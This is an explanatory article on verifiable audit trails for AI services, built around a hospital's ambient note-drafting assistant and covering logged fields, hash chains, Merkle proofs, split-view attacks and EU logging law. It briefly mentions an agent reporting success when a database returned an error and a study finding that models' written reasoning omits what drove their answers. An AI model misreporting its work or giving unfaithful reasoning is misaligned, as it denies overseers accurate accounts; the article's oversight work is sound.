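# Verifiable audit trails for AI systems whose outputs users cannot inspect

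## What users of an AI system cannot see, and what a record can tell them

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of events and decisions that an outsider can check for alterations. Aviation and other safety-critical industries have kept such records for decades. AI developers came to the idea later and for a different reason. Many people now act on the output of software that runs on another company's computers, and they see only that output.

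Most AI services already keep a log, a record of events that the system's operator keeps and may be able to alter. This makes it weaker than an audit trail. A log is good enough for tracing a software fault, since the operator has no reason to deceive itself. After a complaint or a lawsuit, however, the operator may have a reason to alter it, and everyone outside the company has to take the log on trust. An audit trail also tends to cover more. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording human decisions alongside technical events, including who approved a release, who waived a check, and on what grounds.

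### A hospital and its drafting assistant

A hospital's clinicians might produce 10,000 visit notes a day with the help of a vendor's AI assistant, which listens to each consultation and drafts a note for the clinician to edit and sign. In this example, the vendor rents its language model from a model company through an API, an interface through which one company's software sends requests to another's. Such products, called ambient AI scribes, are common. HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026) describes the rollout of one at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system.

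Any such arrangement has three roles. A provider supplies the AI system, a deployer uses it, and a relying party depends on its outputs. Here the vendor and the model company are both providers, and the hospital is the deployer. The relying parties are the clinicians, the patients, and any doctor who later reads the chart. The roles overlap because the hospital also relies on information from the vendor, and the vendor relies on information from the model company.

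Nobody at the hospital can see which model drafted a given note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three commercial scribes and could not get a version identifier from any of them, so they had to label their material by date. The vendor may not know either. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, point out that a provider may serve a smaller or more heavily compressed model than the one it advertises, and that the customer would have trouble noticing.

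Clinicians also cannot see the prompt, the standing instructions that the vendor's software sends to the model with each transcript. In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, better prompts improved the notes, and different models produced different notes from the same prompt. A clinician who notices that the drafts have changed therefore cannot tell whether the vendor changed the prompt or the model.

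The system may take further steps between transcript and draft. Some models generate long intermediate reasoning text, which the provider can withhold. Some also make tool calls, which are requests to other software, for example to fetch the patient's medication list. If the software returns someone else's list, the clinician sees a wrong drug in the draft and no sign of where it came from.

Often the reader cannot see whether the note is right, either. The clinician who was in the room can check the draft against memory, but the next doctor cannot. At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians tried a scribe in July and August 2024 and rated 356 drafts from their own visits. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports omissions in 18% of these drafts, invented content in 11.5%, and in 5.3% an error that could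 do serious harm if nobody corrected it. At that rate, 10,000 notes a day would include 530 drafts with such an error, although the rate may differ elsewhere because the physicians were volunteers and the software is now two years old. The physicians left 15% of drafts unedited, which need not mean carelessness, since they found no fault in two-thirds of the drafts they rated. The edit counts came from the vendor, and technical problems limited the note-by-note figures to 960 of 7,545 drafts.

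Outside evaluators can see little more than the clinicians can. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study in a single medical group, explains that evaluators can measure only the models' outputs because the models are proprietary.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Three cryptographic tools make it possible to check a record without trusting whoever keeps it.

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. It changes if the data change, and nobody can feasibly work back from it to the data except by guessing. SHA-256, the hash function in the open-source library that Ojewale and colleagues built, turns a text of any length into 64 characters, of which these are the first sixteen:

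```
hello  →  2cf24dba5fb0a30e…
Hello  →  185f8db32271fe25…
```

Changing one capital letter in a text changes its whole hash. A hash doesn't reveal the text, but someone who can guess the text can check the guess against the hash, which matters in a hospital. If an entry holds only the hash of "penicillin allergy: yes" or of "penicillin allergy: no", an outsider can hash both phrases and see which one matches. Adding a long secret random number to the text before hashing it prevents this.

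A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given text, and that anyone with the matching public key can check:

```
vendor:    signature = sign(secret key, hash of the draft)
hospital:  check(public key, hash of the draft, signature)  →  valid
```

The signature check fails if anyone has altered a word of the draft. If it succeeds, the vendor cannot plausibly deny having issued that draft, unless somebody stole the vendor's signing key. The signature identifies who vouched for the text but is no evidence that the text is true.

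A commitment is a published fingerprint that fixes data without revealing them. The data might be a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves:

```
1 March:  model company publishes C = hash(weights, random number)
1 June:   auditor receives both, recomputes the hash, compares it with C
```

Between March and June, the company could not have swapped in other weights and still matched C. The random number keeps outsiders from testing guesses about the weights, such as whether the company is selling a freely downloadable model under its own brand. In the more elaborate schemes that Xia and colleagues describe, the owner can reveal only the values at chosen positions and prove that they belong to the committed data.

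The commitment does not show whether the committed weights produced the note that a particular patient is complaining about. The company may have published C in good faith and still have used different weights to answer the hospital's request.

### Four questions about one note

It helps to keep apart four questions that people tend to run together when they ask whether they can trust a record.

| Question | Property | What "yes" means for one visit note |
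|---|---|---|
| Has anyone altered the record? | Integrity | The entries still read as they did when the software wrote them, in the same order |
| Is anything missing? | Completeness | Every event that should have an entry has one, including discarded drafts |
| Does it describe what ran? | Correspondence | The model and prompt named in the entry really produced the draft |
| Was the output good? | Quality | The note agrees with the consultation |

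Integrity, completeness and correspondence can each fail separately. If the vendor rewrites an entry after a complaint, the record loses its integrity. If the assistant drafted the note twice and the software recorded only the second attempt, the record is incomplete even if every surviving entry is genuine. Ojewale and colleagues note that a check of the hashes shows only that the timeline is complete "relative to the stored log", so it cannot detect an event that never entered the log. Correspondence can fail even when the vendor is honest, because its software may accurately record the model name that the model company reported when that name is wrong.

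Suppose all three hold. A patient says during her visit that she is allergic to penicillin. The trail contains hashes of the audio and the transcript, the vendor's prompt, the model version, the draft and the clinician's signed final text. An auditor recomputes the hashes and they match. The entries agree with the hospital's own appointment list and with its count of requests to the vendor. The model company proves that the committed model generated this draft from this prompt. The record is accurate, but the signed note is dangerous because the draft left out the allergy and the clinician did not notice.

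The error is realistic. In one case that Fox and colleagues verified, the clinician asked about allergies and got an answer, but the note listed none and recorded a prescription. In another, the clinician said during a telephone consultation that an examination was impossible, but the note described the rash under a heading for physical examination. Of 565 notes, 177 (31.3%) contained at least one error that AI models upheld on review, under instructions to reject every doubtful claim. No real patients took part, the scribes had no patient records to draw on, and the researchers build evaluation tools for a living, so the figure is best read as a sign that such errors are common.

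Quality also differs in kind from the other three properties, because whether a note is good depends on the standard, while whether someone altered an entry has one answer. When Fox and colleagues changed only the instruction to the reviewing model, the share of suspected errors that it upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Official approval does not guarantee accuracy. The auditor general of Ontario looked at tests of 20 scribe vendors that the province had already approved, and all 20 had some accuracy problem, as reported in Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026).

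### What a record adds when the note is wrong

Even if the hospital spends its money on checking notes, it needs records, because reviewers need something to check the notes against. A note doesn't show what was left out, so only someone with the recording or the transcript can find an omission later.

Records also help investigators trace an error to its source. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* relays the case of a British patient whose record listed demyelination, a kind of nerve damage linked to multiple sclerosis, although the scan had shown "null demyelination". In a chain like the hospital's, such an error could come from the speech recognition, the language model, the vendor's template or a clinician's edit. If the output of each stage is on file, an investigator can look for the first one in which "null" is missing. Explaining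 why it went missing there is harder. Ojewale and colleagues concede that an audit trail gives the sequence of events without a causal explanation, and that it does not replace a clinical review of the charts.

Other failures show up only across many cases. In a scenario from Ojewale and colleagues, a patient safety office notices a cluster of delayed follow-ups after abnormal test results, many of them in visits where an assistant drafted the note. The office needs to know which version and which prompt were active at each visit, and how often clinicians accepted the draft with little or no change. Individual vigilance is a poor substitute for such records. If a new prompt raises the share of notes that lack a follow-up instruction from 1% to 2%, a clinician who writes 25 notes a day goes from one such note every four days to one every two, and will probably not notice. Across the hospital,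 the daily count rises from about 100 to about 200, far more than the 10 or 15 by which it would vary by chance.

Someone still has to review enough notes to obtain those counts, because small samples give imprecise error rates. When Fox and colleagues looked at only a fifth of their notes (115), the 95% interval for the error rate ran from 20.5% to 36.6%, too wide to distinguish two products whose error rates differ by ten percentage points. The notes must also carry version labels. Theirs had none, and 121 of the 565 dated from June and the rest from August, so nobody can tell whether the two batches came from the same software.

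The argument that audit trails deter misconduct is plausible but untested. A model company that signs a statement of which model served each request takes a risk if it secretly substitutes a cheaper one, because the signed statement may later be used as evidence against it. Ojewale and colleagues leave it to future field experiments to test whether companies or clinicians behave differently when an audit trail exists.

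Finally, a record can give someone grounds to seek a remedy. Much of the responsibility now rests on the person who signs the note. In Great Britain, according to Fox and colleagues, a scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review does not count as a medical device, because the clinician reviews the result. In the United States, HealthDay reports, Raj Ratwani, a safety researcher at the hospital group MedStar Health, said that no federal safeguard exists to vet scribe software. The clinician's signature may be the only step that anyone can prove without an audit trail. An audit trail lets the hospital hold the vendor to a contract that names a model version, and lets a patient show what the draft contained before anyone signed it. It may also embarrass the hospital, for instance by showing that a clinician signed a long note within seconds of opening it.

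### Where the idea came from

The model for AI audit trails is the flight data recorder. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent for robots that continuously records sensor readings and internal states, so that investigators can find out how and why a robot caused an accident. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) compared it with existing recorders, which keep only the latest data, about 17 to 25 hours in an aircraft and as little as 30 seconds in a car. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues then set out a draft standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues called on standards bodies to draw up audit trail requirements for safety-critical AI, covering design and testing as well as operation, and noted that none existed yet. Unlike flight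 data, which the recorder's casing protects from a crash, an AI service's data need protection chiefly from the company that stores them.

### The order of the work

The hospital has to make seven decisions to build and use an audit trail. Their order matters because the early ones limit the later ones.

1. What to record. Nobody can recover an event that no one wrote down.
2. How to make altered and missing entries detectable. The usual means are hash chains and Merkle trees, which link many hashes so that one short value fixes them all.
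3. How to tie the record to the model that ran. An outsider can re-run the model or test its outputs, rely on processors that vouch for the software running on them, or ask for a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a computation took place as claimed without exposing its private inputs.
4. How to reconstruct an incident from the entries once a note has done harm.
5. Whom to appoint as auditor, and how much access to grant.
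6. What a certificate should promise, for which version and use, and on what conditions.
7. Which changes call for a new test. A new model version, for instance, can reach the hospital through the API without any change to the vendor's own software.

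## Deciding what to record

The vendor's software could record thousands of details about each visit note, most of which would never help anyone. It is easier to choose which ones to record by first imagining a complaint. Suppose the patient with the penicillin allergy has had a reaction, and a safety officer at the hospital has to find out why. The software should record the fields she would need to answer her questions.

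| Question after the complaint | What someone must have recorded | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the patient say? | The audio or the transcript | Vendor |
| What else did the model receive? | The prompt version and any data fetched from the chart | Vendor |
| Which model answered, and with what settings? | Model version, settings, any switch to a backup model | Model company, vendor |
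| What did the clinician see and change? | The draft, the signed text, the times of opening and signing | Vendor, hospital |
| Who decided to use this version here? | The approval, its reasons and its limits | Vendor, hospital |
| Which other patients does this affect? | The same version labels on every note | All three |

The last question is the easiest to overlook, because it depends on labels attached to notes that nobody has complained about.

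The officer also needs to be able to trace the signed note back to its inputs. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small open-source library in which each event lists the earlier events it depends on. The signed note links to the draft, and the draft links to the transcript and the medication list. Without these links, she would have to match entries by timestamp, which is unreliable when the software is handling hundreds of visits at once.

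Some of the most useful entries record things that failed to happen. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on logging from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), counts an expected change that does not occur as an event. A draft still unsigned after 24 hours and a weekly accuracy check that did not run would both qualify. Software can't detect these omissions unless the hospital sets the deadlines in advance.

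A regulator may have a narrower question than the officer. In the same draft, traceability under the EU's AI Act means being able to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet that test without including the transcript.

### Decisions made before the first note

Much of what the officer needs to know happened months before the visit. Ojewale and colleagues divide a system's life into stages and specify what to record at each.

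The model company is responsible for recording the first stage, the training of the underlying model. Its trail should cover the sources and licences of the training data, the filtering, the training configuration and the evaluations behind the decision to release. The hospital will rarely see any of this. Ojewale and colleagues therefore propose signed pointers, which are references to entries in another organisation's trail with a few non-sensitive fields, such as a version number and a hash. The hospital's auditor can use a pointer to check the link between the two trails without seeing the model company's confidential records.

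When the vendor selects a model, it should record the exact version, whether it rents or downloads the model, the licence terms, the documentation it relied on, the intended and excluded uses, and the person responsible. This entry documents which model the vendor believed it was renting, which matters if the model company later serves a different one.

The vendor then adapts the model by training it further or configuring it. Configuration includes the prompt, the documents the system can search, the definitions of its tools and its safety rules. Ojewale and colleagues want a version number, an author and a date for each of these, because a one-line change to the prompt can alter 10,000 notes a day while the model stays the same. This part of the record should also include the evaluation results, with the data used and the weaknesses known at the time of approval.

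At deployment, the trail should record where and when the approved version went into use, who can change the system or roll it back, and what uses it was approved for. If the hospital approved the assistant for adult primary care and the complaint comes from the children's clinic, the officer can see at once that someone used it outside its approval.

Once the assistant is in use, the entries cover recurring checks and incidents, including who assessed each incident and what they decided. An update needs a stated reason, a fresh evaluation and an approval that links the new version to the old one.

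Ojewale and colleagues give human decisions their own event types. An approval authorises something, a risk waiver permits a departure from the normal controls for a limited time or scope, and an attestation records that someone vouches for a statement, such as that an evaluation was complete. Each entry names the person who decided, the reasons, the systems concerned, any restrictions and the supporting documents. Suppose the hospital's medical director allows the assistant to be used in the children's clinic until 30 November, although the vendor hasn't finished testing it on children's visits. That end date would be easy to forget in an email, but software can read it from a structured entry and flag any note from the children's clinic after that day. A sector could also adopt a rule that no deployment may appear in the trail without an earlier approval that covers it.

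People may write less candid reasons for their decisions if they know that an outsider may read them, and software will accept "reviewed and approved" as a rationale. Ojewale and colleagues demonstrate the recording of decisions with a working software library but report no trial in an organisation, so nobody knows how informative the entries would be. The hospital can reduce the problem by requiring each approval to include the hash of the evaluation report behind it, since a stock phrase is harder to substitute for a hash than for a written reason.

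### Eight fields for one action

For the moment-to-moment behaviour of the system, the most detailed scheme comes from Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*. They built a prototype for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks through many tool calls. Each event has eight fields:

1. Intent: the action that the model proposed, as a tool name with its inputs.
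2. Policy evaluation: the automatic checks that examined the proposal, their verdicts (allow, deny or escalate) and the version of the rules.
3. Human approval: whether a person authorised the action, who it was, what the request for approval showed them, and when they agreed.
4. Execution: the command that actually ran, with its exact parameters.
5. Effects: the observable result, such as a returned value, a change in the data or an error.
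6. Context: hashes of the documents the agent retrieved, the tool outputs it used, and whether it was working in a test or a live system.
7. Code: hashes of the agent software and its tools.
8. Delegation: who asked the agent to act, with what authority, and a pointer to the requester's own entry.

Recording what the model proposed separately from what was executed helps catch faults that occur between the model and the outside world. If the model proposes to file a note under one patient and a software fault files it under another, a log of proposals alone would not show the error. The effects field records only what an observer could see, not the agent's interpretation, because an agent may report success when the database returned an error.

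The approval field needs particular care because any program can write a clinician's name into it. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to the specific action. What the clinician saw also matters, because a signature is weaker evidence of approval if the screen showed only the top half of the note.

A drafting assistant takes few actions, and the one with consequences is the filing of a signed note in the patient's chart. A complete entry for that action might look like this, with shortened hashes:

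```
RECORD    in the trail, no clinical content
  event_id        filing-0004417
  time            2026-10-06T09:58:32Z
  event_type      note_filed
  deployment_id   scribe-adult-primary-care
  model_id        M-4.2 (as reported by model company)
  payload_hash    9c41e7b2…
  previous_hash   51d0ab88…

PAYLOAD   encrypted, stored separately
  random_number   e07f55c1…
  1 intent        file_note(visit 83121, draft 7b90c3d4…)
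  2 policy        rule set 12: required headings present → allow
  3 approval      clinician 2207, full draft on screen
                  opened 09:58:02, signed 09:58:31, no edits
                  signature 30ae19f6…
  4 execution     chart.write(visit 83121, text 7b90c3d4…)
  5 effects       chart system replied: saved as version 1
  6 context       audio 1f6e02aa…, transcript c82d9b17…
                  medication list 44b1f3e0…, fetched 09:41:50
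                  live system
  7 code          vendor app 5.18.0 a9d3710c…
                  prompt version 31 0e67b4d9…
                  chart connector 66f2c85e…
  8 delegation    hospital → vendor: draft, and file once signed
                  draft event d51c40b6…
                  model company request R-77120
```

The officer can learn several things from this entry before she decrypts any clinical text. The clinician signed 29 seconds after opening the draft. The hashes in the intent and execution fields match, so the chart received exactly the text the model drafted. The automatic check looked for headings but did not compare the draft with the transcript. Her next step is to decrypt the draft and transcript and look for the allergy in both.

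Bindschaedler and colleagues define the code field in terms of the agent's software and tools, and do not mention the model version or the vendor's prompt. The sample entry therefore places the prompt under code and adds two items from outside the eight fields, model_id and deployment_id, which come from the schema of Ojewale and colleagues. The version is marked "as reported" to show readers that the vendor cannot confirm it.

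One entry per note would leave out rejected drafts. Each draft, model request and fetch from the chart should be recorded as a separate event, with links between them.

### What the records would take up

The first two rows below use the 512 bytes per event that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured on simulated workloads. The other two use rough assumptions: a 15-minute consultation, a total of 20 kilobytes for the transcript, draft and signed note, and speech compressed to 32 kilobits a second.

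| What the hospital keeps | Per note | Per day (10,000 notes) | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record | 512 bytes | 5 MB | 1.9 GB |
| Eight linked records | 4 kB | 41 MB | 15 GB |
| Encrypted texts | 20 kB | 200 MB | 73 GB |
| Encrypted audio | 3.6 MB | 36 GB | 13 TB |

A year of single records would fit on a cheap memory stick, and a year of encrypted texts would fit on a laptop. Only the audio is large enough for storage cost to matter much, and the objection to keeping the rest is confidentiality.

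### Full text or fingerprints only

The first argument for keeping only hashes is that it limits the damage from a leak. A full-text trail is a second copy of everything patients told their doctors, and a company the patients have never heard of may hold it. Ojewale and colleagues advise favoring metadata over raw text, and warn that logs should not become a pretext for surveillance of workers or users. Nakrani's library can store the hash of a source document instead of the document itself, and the hash later proves exactly which bytes the system used.

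That proof works only if somebody still has the document. If the vendor deletes the transcript after a month, the officer has nothing to compare with the hash in the trail and cannot tell whether the patient mentioned penicillin. Data that change cause the same problem less obviously. If the chart system shows only the current medication list, nobody can reproduce the list that the assistant fetched at 09:41 once it has been updated. The hospital then needs a stored snapshot or a chart system that can return old versions.

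A reasonable compromise is to put hashes in the trail and keep the encrypted contents elsewhere, as the sample entry does. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own encryption key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and read only those events. This protects other patients as long as the audit is cooperative. But their scheme computes all the keys in a batch from one batch key, so an investigator who obtains that key through a court order can read the entire batch.

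The prompt contains no patient data and changes rarely, so one copy of each version is enough, and each note can refer to the relevant version by its hash. If the vendor regards the prompt as a trade secret, it can keep the text and give the hospital only the hash, under terms that require the vendor to produce the text after an incident.

### Whether to keep the model's reasoning

An investigator would want to read any intermediate reasoning the model wrote. If the reasoning contains "patient denies allergies", the error probably arose when the model read the transcript. If the reasoning mentions the allergy correctly, the error more likely arose when the model wrote the note.

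Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave reasoning text out of their recorder. Its format varies between providers and versions, so tools built to search it may stop working after an update. It can expose private information and the provider's intellectual property. The provider's contract may also forbid customers from logging it, and if the provider hides it, the vendor has nothing to log.

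A deeper objection is that a model's written reasoning may not describe what drove its answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which models were shown worked multiple-choice examples whose correct answer was always the first option. The models then tended to choose the first option on new questions, and their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models are long out of date, but the experiment shows that plausible reasoning can omit the actual cause. An investigator who trusted it could correct the wrong part of the system.

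These objections count against treating the reasoning as an explanation, but they are weaker against keeping it as evidence of what the model wrote, as a police file keeps a witness statement that may be false. Where the contract allows, the hospital should have the vendor store the text encrypted, for a shorter time than the rest of the trail, with a label warning readers how far to rely on it. Where the provider withholds the text, the hospital can ask for a hash of it with each answer. The provider could then disclose the reasoning after an incident but could not change it first without detection. In either case, the trail has to be adequate without the reasoning, because the next model's reasoning may be harder to read or the provider may stop supplying any.

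### Retention and erasure

Some harms take a long time to appear. If a draft leaves out the follow-up for a suspicious scan, the patient may learn of it only when a cancer has spread, perhaps years later. Where the harm from a hazardous situation would be irreversible, CEN's draft standard requires the provider to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. But keeping logs longer also gives their contents more time to leak. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a commentary from a German technology association, summarises a draft international standard under which only logs needed for regulatory or legal purposes should be kept long term.

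The hospital could set a different retention period for each kind of data. It could keep the records for as long as the chart itself, since they are small and contain no clinical text. It could keep the transcripts and drafts for several years and most of the audio for a few months. It could keep some audio longer, namely a random sample for measuring error rates and any recording connected with an open complaint. The exact periods depend on national rules for medical records and on how late patients can sue.

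A permanent trail may also conflict with a patient's right to have data erased. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people that right, with exceptions for legal duties, public health and legal claims. The exceptions may cover the hospital's chart but not the vendor's copy of the audio. Yet if each entry contains the hash of the one before, removing an entry leaves a visible break in the trail.

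The usual answer is to keep personal data out of the trail, encrypt it, and destroy the key when the data has to be deleted. The encrypted text may survive in backups, but nobody can read it, and the chain of hashes stays intact. Whether this works depends on how the keys are derived. In the scheme of Bindschaedler and colleagues, anyone with the batch key can recompute the key for each event, so deleting one event's key achieves nothing. They point out that the operator has to destroy or replace the batch key material. In a batch of 100 notes, that would make the other 99 patients' notes unreadable too, unless the hospital re-encrypted them first. The batch keys can also be regenerated from a master secret for as long as it exists. A hospital that expects deletion requests from individual patients would do better with an independent random key for each note. At 32 bytes a key, that adds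 only 320 kilobytes a day.

Data left in the trail can still identify someone. A bare hash does not make guessable personal data anonymous, because an ordinary laptop can hash all 100 million eight-digit patient numbers in minutes. The random number in the sample entry's encrypted payload blocks such guessing, and no one can recover it once the hospital destroys the key. The visit time and clinic name may still identify one person when combined with an appointment list. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore do not claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR. They say that whether it does depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and how easily someone can link the metadata to a person.

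### What European law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires systems classed as high-risk to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor its operation in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The Article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, so providers of other high-risk systems have to work out their own fields. Logs for remote biometric identification must contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

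Article 19 requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep the automatically generated logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the logs the deployer controls. Six months is far too short for the missed scan. The duties also don't normally cover a company that only rents out a general-purpose model, because it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the high-risk system. The hospital and the vendor should therefore write the model company's logging and retention duties into their contracts.

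None of this is in force yet. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, sets Article 12 to apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, including those on medical devices. An assistant that only drafts notes may fall into neither group. It is not clearly a listed use, and whether it counts as a medical device depends on what it does and what the vendor claims for it.

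Article 12 does not require hashes, signatures or any other cryptographic evidence of tampering. *EU AI Act Article 12*, a page by the vendor TensorTrail, presents hash chains and Merkle roots among its ways to meet the Article, so a hurried buyer might conclude that the law demands them. Bindschaedler and colleagues, who have built such a system, state that the Article does not prescribe it. Nakrani also concedes that a tamper-evident trail does not by itself establish compliance with any regulation. A vendor can satisfy Article 12 with an ordinary log, so a hospital that wants its records to convince an outsider has to ask for tamper evidence in the contract.

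Technical standards are meant to supply the detail that the Article lacks. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, had reached its final draft by June 2026. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, already refers to "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", so the international standard may since have been published, although the page lists the European version as a final draft. According to VDE's summary of the 2025 draft, the standard calls for log entries during routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. It also covers failed operations, retries and switches to a fallback, so the log would show that the assistant used a backup model on a busy afternoon. The standard offers a sample data structure but no fixed schema, so two compliant vendors may produce logs that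 a hospital cannot easily combine.

The European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on the international one and relates it to the Act. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, the European body for electrical standards, produced the draft, which went out for comment on 28 May 2026 and may still change. It uses "integrity" to mean accuracy and completeness, so a vendor that claims integrity under the standard is not thereby claiming that its entries are unaltered. Following the standard will create a legal presumption of compliance only after the EU cites it in its Official Journal. CEN plans to publish it on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first logging duties begin.

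## Making altered and missing entries detectable

The vendor's software writes the entries, and the vendor controls the computer that stores them. After the penicillin complaint, the vendor could edit the entry for that visit, delete it, or show the hospital one history and the patient's lawyer another. A few cryptographic methods that need little computing power make all three detectable. An event that never entered the trail is harder to detect, because that depends on someone outside the vendor also keeping records.

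### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it:

```
entry 1   draft, visit 83120
entry 2   draft, visit 83121        previous = hash(entry 1)
entry 3   signature, visit 83121    previous = hash(entry 2)
entry 4   note filed, visit 83121   previous = hash(entry 3)
```

If the vendor changes entry 2, its hash no longer matches the value stored in entry 3. Removing an entry from the middle or swapping two entries breaks the chain in the same way. Anyone with a copy of the log can find the break by recomputing the hashes in order. Nakrani's library took 1.21 seconds to do this for 100,000 entries.

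However, the vendor can repair the break. After changing entry 2, it can put that entry's new hash into entry 3, recompute entry 3's hash, and repeat this to the end of the chain. The chain is then valid but contains a false history. Nakrani acknowledges that anyone who controls the storage can do this. With eight entries per note, the hospital's trail grows by about 29 million entries a year. At the slowest recording speed in Nakrani's tests, 39 microseconds an entry, one processor core could rebuild a year's entries in about 19 minutes.

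A vendor can delete an embarrassing entry even more easily if it is the last one in the log, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain.

Both tricks fail if someone outside the vendor holds a recent hash. Suppose the vendor sends the hospital the 32-byte hash of its last entry every evening. If the vendor later changes that entry or any earlier one, the rebuilt chain will no longer match the hash the hospital holds.

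A chain is inconvenient for checking a single entry, though. To connect the penicillin entry to that evening's hash, the patient's lawyer would need every entry in between, which could be most of the day's 80,000 records, nearly all of them about other patients.

### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

A Merkle tree hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the resulting hashes in pairs, until one value, called the root, remains. The root depends on every entry, so altering or removing any of them changes the root.

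SHA-256 is too laborious to compute by hand, so this example uses a two-digit toy hash. The combined hash of two entries in the tree is the last two digits of (3 × left hash) + (7 × right hash) + 1. A forger could defeat this rule in minutes, but the tree works the same way with a real hash.

```
                 34                    root
             /        \
         94              93            entries 1-4, entries 5-8
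        /  \            /  \
     66      85      50      06        pairs
    /  \    /  \    /  \    /  \
   12  47  83  05  61  38  29  74      entries 1 to 8
```

Suppose the sixth entry, whose hash is 38, belongs to the penicillin visit, and the hospital saved the root 34 at the time. The vendor gives the lawyer that entry and three other hashes: 61, 06 and 94. The lawyer computes the hash of the entry, which is 38, and works up to the root:

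```
61 and 38  →  3×61 + 7×38 + 1 = 450  →  50
50 and 06  →  3×50 + 7×06 + 1 = 193  →  93
94 and 93  →  3×94 + 7×93 + 1 = 934  →  34   matches the saved root
```

If the vendor had altered the entry so that its hash became 39, the same steps would give 57, then 14, then 81. The three extra hashes, called an inclusion proof, let the lawyer check one entry without seeing the other seven.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. A tree of a million entries needs 20 hashes, because doubling 1 twenty times gives 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, that is 640 bytes. A tree of the hospital's 80,000 daily entries needs 17 hashes, or 544 bytes.

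Real implementations also have to distinguish entries from pairs of hashes. Otherwise the vendor could present the two hashes beneath an inner node as if they were an entry, and the proof would succeed. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a specification for public logs of website certificates, prevents this by requiring a 0 byte in front of each entry and a 1 byte in front of each pair before hashing.

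### Consistency proofs

The tree grows as the assistant drafts more notes, so the vendor keeps publishing new roots. The hospital has to check that each new tree contains the old one unchanged, and a consistency proof lets it do so without downloading either tree.

Suppose the hospital saved the root when the example tree held only six entries. That root was 33, from combining 94 and 50. Later the vendor publishes 34 as the root for eight entries and supplies the hashes 94, 50 and 06.

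```
old root   94 and 50  →  3×94 + 7×50 + 1 = 633  →  33   matches
           50 and 06  →  3×50 + 7×06 + 1 = 193  →  93
new root   94 and 93  →  3×94 + 7×93 + 1 = 934  →  34   matches
```

The hashes 94 and 50 are computed from the first six entries, and the hospital has used the same two values to rebuild both roots. The vendor must therefore have added entries without changing the earlier ones. With a real hash function, the vendor could not find substitute values that fit both roots. Laurie and colleagues show that such a proof needs at most ⌈log₂(n)⌉ + 1 hashes, where n is the number of entries in the larger tree. For a year of the hospital's entries, that is 26 hashes, or 832 bytes.

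Bindschaedler and colleagues use a simpler design in their Agent Flight Recorder. It builds a separate tree for each batch of, say, 100 events and links the batches in a chain:

```
R(t) = hash( M(t), R(t−1) )
```

M(t) is the Merkle root of batch t, and R(t) is the value that the recorder publishes. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next published value no longer matches the one computed from the remaining batches. To check a long period, an auditor has to go through every batch in it. For the hospital's year, that would mean a small download of about 292,000 hashes, or 9 megabytes.

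### Two histories for two readers

A consistency proof compares two roots that one person holds, so a dishonest vendor could maintain two trees and show one to the hospital and the other to the lawyer. Each tree would pass every check described so far. This attack is called a split view, or equivocation. Laurie and colleagues admit that a log can defeat their auditing this way, and say that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

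Readers can catch a split view only by comparing what they have seen. According to *Fortress* (2026), existing systems either publish the roots on a bulletin board that everyone trusts or have users exchange them, which is called gossip. *VCT* (2026) applies gossip to conversations with language models. Two of a user's devices exchange signed summaries of the account's history over an encrypted channel. If the summaries conflict, the devices produce evidence that a third party can check offline.

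The hospital's clinics would gain little by comparing roots in this way, because the vendor could show the same false tree to the entire hospital. The comparison has to include someone to whom the vendor might want to show a different tree, such as the lawyer or a regulator. Gossip has limits even when people take part. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) finds in a formal analysis that sharing signed roots helps to detect an operator who equivocates, but that the operator can still hide something from a monitor while a client sees it.

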